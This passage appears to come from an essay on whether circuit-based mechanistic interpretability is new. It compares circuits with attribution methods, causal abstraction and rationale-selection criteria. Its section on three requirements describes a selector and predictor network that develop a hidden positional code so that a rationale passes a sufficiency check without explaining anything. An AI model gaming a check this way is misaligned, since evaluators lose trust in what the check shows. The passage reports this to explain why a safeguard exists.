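A stricter version of the test, in which K can contain any components of the model, including those outside the circuit, and agreement must be exact, would always single out one smallest circuit. In a + 5b − 5c, ablating b takes the model from 1 to −4 but leaves the circuit {a} at 1, so {a} now fails. Suppose two different circuits, C and D, both pass. Then ablating everything outside C never changes the output, whatever else is already ablated, and the same is true of D. Ablating everything outside C and then everything outside D therefore doesn't change the output either, so the circuit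 made of the components that C and D share also passes. If C and D were the same size, this shared circuit would be smaller than both, so two different circuits can't both be the smallest.

The drawback of this circuit is its size, because it has to include every component that could matter after any combination of ablations. In a large model, that may be nearly all of them.

#### A sum rule for weights

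Sharkey's post also gives the sum rule a new use in parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler pieces that add up to the original weights. Sharkey argues that no mechanism can then be missing, and that at worst some pieces are less simple than they could be. One commenter asks what happens if researchers understand most of the pieces but can't explain a big one. Another suggests that if the mechanisms overlap heavily, the method might return the original model as a single piece.

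These objections apply equally to error nodes, which make the sums in an attribution graph exact even if nobody can interpret the nodes. Sharkey presents parameter decomposition as an early idea.

A defender of circuits can fairly answer the claim that the two fields are the same by saying that any method of explaining a complicated system will need controls and will sometimes support more than one explanation. But this is a weak answer to the forum critic's narrower complaint that circuit researchers should have expected these problems because others had already published them.

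### Structure that attributions must ignore

Implementation invariance seems to separate attributions from circuits completely, because it means attributions cannot depend on how a network is built, which is what a circuit describes.

The argument is sound for credits to inputs, but it does not cover credits to components, which also change when someone builds the network differently. Neuron Shapley and conductance are attribution methods that credit components, so the distinction is between inputs and internal parts, not between attribution and circuits.

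Circuit researchers were also not the first to study the internal parts of neural networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe list studies from 2017 onward that linked single neurons to sentiment, syntax or bias, and many of these studies used interventions to check the link. By 2019, researchers had correlational and causal evidence that some attention heads track grammatical relations.

Circuit research has a stronger claim to novelty in explaining how parts connect. Earlier work had described individual heads with predictable behaviour, whereas the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads combine. Saphra and Wiegreffe say this went a step beyond earlier work and excited the existing field. Circuits were therefore a new object of explanation compared with pixels or words, but less of a change from neurons and heads.

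### Agreement after joint removals

The all-subsets test is the best candidate for a new test. It compares the circuit and the model after removing every possible subset of the circuit's components. One credit per component can't contain that much information, as the identical credits for OR, AND and ADDER show.

Sensitivity-n, from 2017, anticipated part of this. If an attribution has to satisfy it for every n, the credits must predict the effect of every joint removal, just as the circuit must in the all-subsets test. With Rᵢ for the credit of component i, the two requirements are:

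| Requirement | Condition | Which sets K |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-n for every n | Σ Rᵢ over K = m(M) − m(M∖K) | All sets of components |
| All-subsets test | m(C∖K) = m(M∖K) | All subsets of the circuit |

Sensitivity-n and the all-subsets test both compare a prediction with m(M∖K), the model's score after K is removed, but they compute the prediction differently. Sensitivity-n adds up credits, so its prediction can be right for every K only if the effects are additive. The all-subsets test runs what is left of the circuit, which can contain interactions. For OR, the circuit {a, b} passes the all-subsets test perfectly, although no pair of credits can satisfy sensitivity-n. Ancona and colleagues therefore had the idea of checking every joint removal, but they applied it to sums of credits, which could not pass on most networks.

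A sum could match the output under joint removals if it gave credits to groups of components as well as to single ones. For OR, the credits would be 1 for a, 1 for b and −1 for the pair, and these give the right output for every combination. The claim that no sum can express agreement under joint removals is therefore true only of sums with one term per component. The number of terms in the longer sum can grow exponentially with the number of components, whereas a circuit can represent the same interactions compactly.

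Causal abstraction is a closer precedent. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and colleagues have developed it as a theory of explanation for neural networks since 2020. They begin with a simple high-level model of how a network might do a task. This model is faithful if the causal effects of its parts summarise those of the network's parts, which researchers check by making matching changes to both. The all-subsets test has the same form, with the circuit as the simple model and ablation as the change. A commenter on *EIS V* makes a similar point about causal scrubbing and suspects that the method's developers had not engaged deeply with this earlier work.

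*Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023) also places both traditions in one framework, treating LIME and circuit explanations as special cases of causal abstraction. Attributions and circuits are then both simplified causal models, and they differ in which interventions they are supposed to predict. This makes the dispute more about how many interventions an explanation has to predict correctly than about whether circuits are new. The all-subsets test requires correct predictions for far more interventions than sufficiency or comprehensiveness does, so it changes the standard even though the underlying idea is older.

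### A mechanism that experiments could refute

Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the case for a distinct kind of explanation in philosophical terms. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that an explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

- It is model-level, so it explains the network itself and not a larger system built around it, such as one that samples text or uses tools.
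- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it follows a continuous chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. "Metals expand when heated" cites a law, whereas "the atoms vibrate more and move apart" describes a mechanism.
- It is falsifiable, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper, takes to mean that it makes testable predictions.

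The ban on gaps is a completeness requirement distinct from the sum rule and the removal test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect it to a stricter kind of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer also closely match the model's activations. They contrast such explanations with "just-so stories" that happen to fit a network's behaviour on some inputs.

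The gap-free chain separates the two traditions better than falsifiability does, since an attribution to inputs leaves out everything between input and output. The sum rule holds by construction, but other attribution claims are falsifiable, such as the claim that a model relied on certain words, which *ERASER* tests by deleting those words.

Many circuits would fail this condition too. The indirect-object circuit leaves the MLP blocks unexplained, and attribution graphs take attention patterns as given. Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss a similar definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output, and they note that it would exclude most early circuit research. Induction heads account for only part of that path. A full explanation would also have to cover how the model detects a repeating pattern and how it turns the copied information into a prediction.

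Another difficulty is whether there is a single mechanism to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is. They argue that if an explanation predicts a network's activations layer by layer, it would be a miracle if that explanation were far from the truth. In their view, Nanda and colleagues' account of a small network that does modular arithmetic comes close to this standard, while some other explanations lose accuracy when they replace parts of the model.

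Méloux and colleagues are sceptical, because exhaustive searches in toy models have found several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. They recommend treating explanations as useful summaries whose form depends on the questions asked. The layer-by-layer requirement partly answers their objection, since it rules out explanations that match only the output. But two explanations could predict the same activations on ordinary inputs and different results after an intervention, so choosing between them would still require joint ablations.

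Refuting an explanation is also less clear-cut than the definition suggests. The indirect-object circuit failed its hardest completeness test, and the researchers who found it treated it as imperfect rather than wrong. That was reasonable, but it means that completeness is in practice a matter of degree, with no agreed point at which an explanation has failed.

### Three requirements at once

Wang and colleagues required a circuit to be faithful, complete and minimal. Each requirement is easy to meet without the others, so the combination might seem to be the new contribution. But *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) had already proposed three similar requirements for rationales:

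- Sufficiency: the selected words predict the label as well as the full text does.
- Comprehensiveness: the remaining words predict it worse by at least a fixed amount.
- Compactness: the selection contains few words, in few separate stretches.

The paper explains why the second requirement is necessary. In the method it improves on, one network selects words and another predicts the label from them. The two networks can develop a code. For example, the first could select only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one, so that the second can read the label from the word's position. The rationale is then sufficient and as short as possible, but it doesn't explain why a review is negative or positive. This cheating can be detected from the words left out, because they still contain all the evidence for the label.

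To prevent this, the researchers added a third network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words, and trained the selector to make that network fail. They proved that a selection satisfying all three requirements minimises the combined loss. DiscoGP, the circuit-finding method from 2024, has the same three-part structure.

The rationale method is stricter in one respect, because it trains a third network to predict the label from the leftover words, whereas circuit researchers run the rest of the model as it stands. The milder circuit test makes sense for explaining an existing model, since information the model never uses is not part of how it works.

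Minimality has changed more than the other two requirements. Compactness limits the number of words but doesn't require each word to matter. Wang and colleagues' criterion requires each component to matter, while still allowing for redundant ones. They therefore use an old combination of requirements but treat redundancy in a new way.

### How old the aim is

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) says the field aims to "completely specify a neural network's computation". Attribution methods never aimed at this. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to account for one output in terms of its inputs, and their rule does that exactly.

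Other researchers have tried to replace a whole network with something readable. Casper lists methods for extracting decision trees from networks and for converting networks into short programs, and compares circuit research to program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program that meets a given specification. According to Casper, some of this work seems to be ahead of the safety community on that community's own goals. A commenter thinks the comparison is worth exploring but that "reinventing" is much too strong a word.

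The commenter has a point, because most of these methods aim at something slightly different. A decision tree that gives the same outputs as a network is enough for someone who wants a readable substitute, but it fails Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard unless its steps match the network's own. Casper does mention one exception, a method that turns networks into symbolic graphs meant to be faithful to their mechanisms.

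The larger aim also assumes that people can understand the model's concepts, since otherwise they could not understand a complete account of its internals. Attribution to inputs does not need this assumption, because people can already read the words in a prompt and can understand a list of the important ones whatever happens inside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption explanatory optimism. They describe it as essential to the field but offer no argument that it is true.

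They also deny that an explanation can be complete without qualification. How precise it needs to be depends on its purpose, and researchers first have to choose a measure of precision. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, but not to guarantee that the model is safe. At the highest precision, an explanation would include a lot of noise along with the mechanism. The standard can still be ambitious, but anyone who claims to have met it would have to state how closely the explanation matches the model, and by which measure.

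The closest precedent for the aim may be outside AI. Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability inherited its basic ideas from computational neuroscience and connectionism, including the idea that networks represent things and spread those representations over many neurons. Its methods also have parallels in neuroscience. Neuroscientists burn or cool parts of the brain to see what stops working, and since 1959 they have identified what neurons do by finding the stimuli that excite them most. One commenter doubts that these parallels mean much, since researchers in nearly every science learn by increasing or decreasing something.

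If Sharkey is right, the aim of understanding how a network of neurons works is old, and only its application to artificial networks is new. The aim is easier to test on these networks because researchers can record every activation exactly, repeat any experiment and change any part, none of which is possible with a brain. Adam Shai, another commenter, is less hopeful. Because experiments on these models are so easy and yet the results so far are limited, Shai suspects that researchers lack the right framework.
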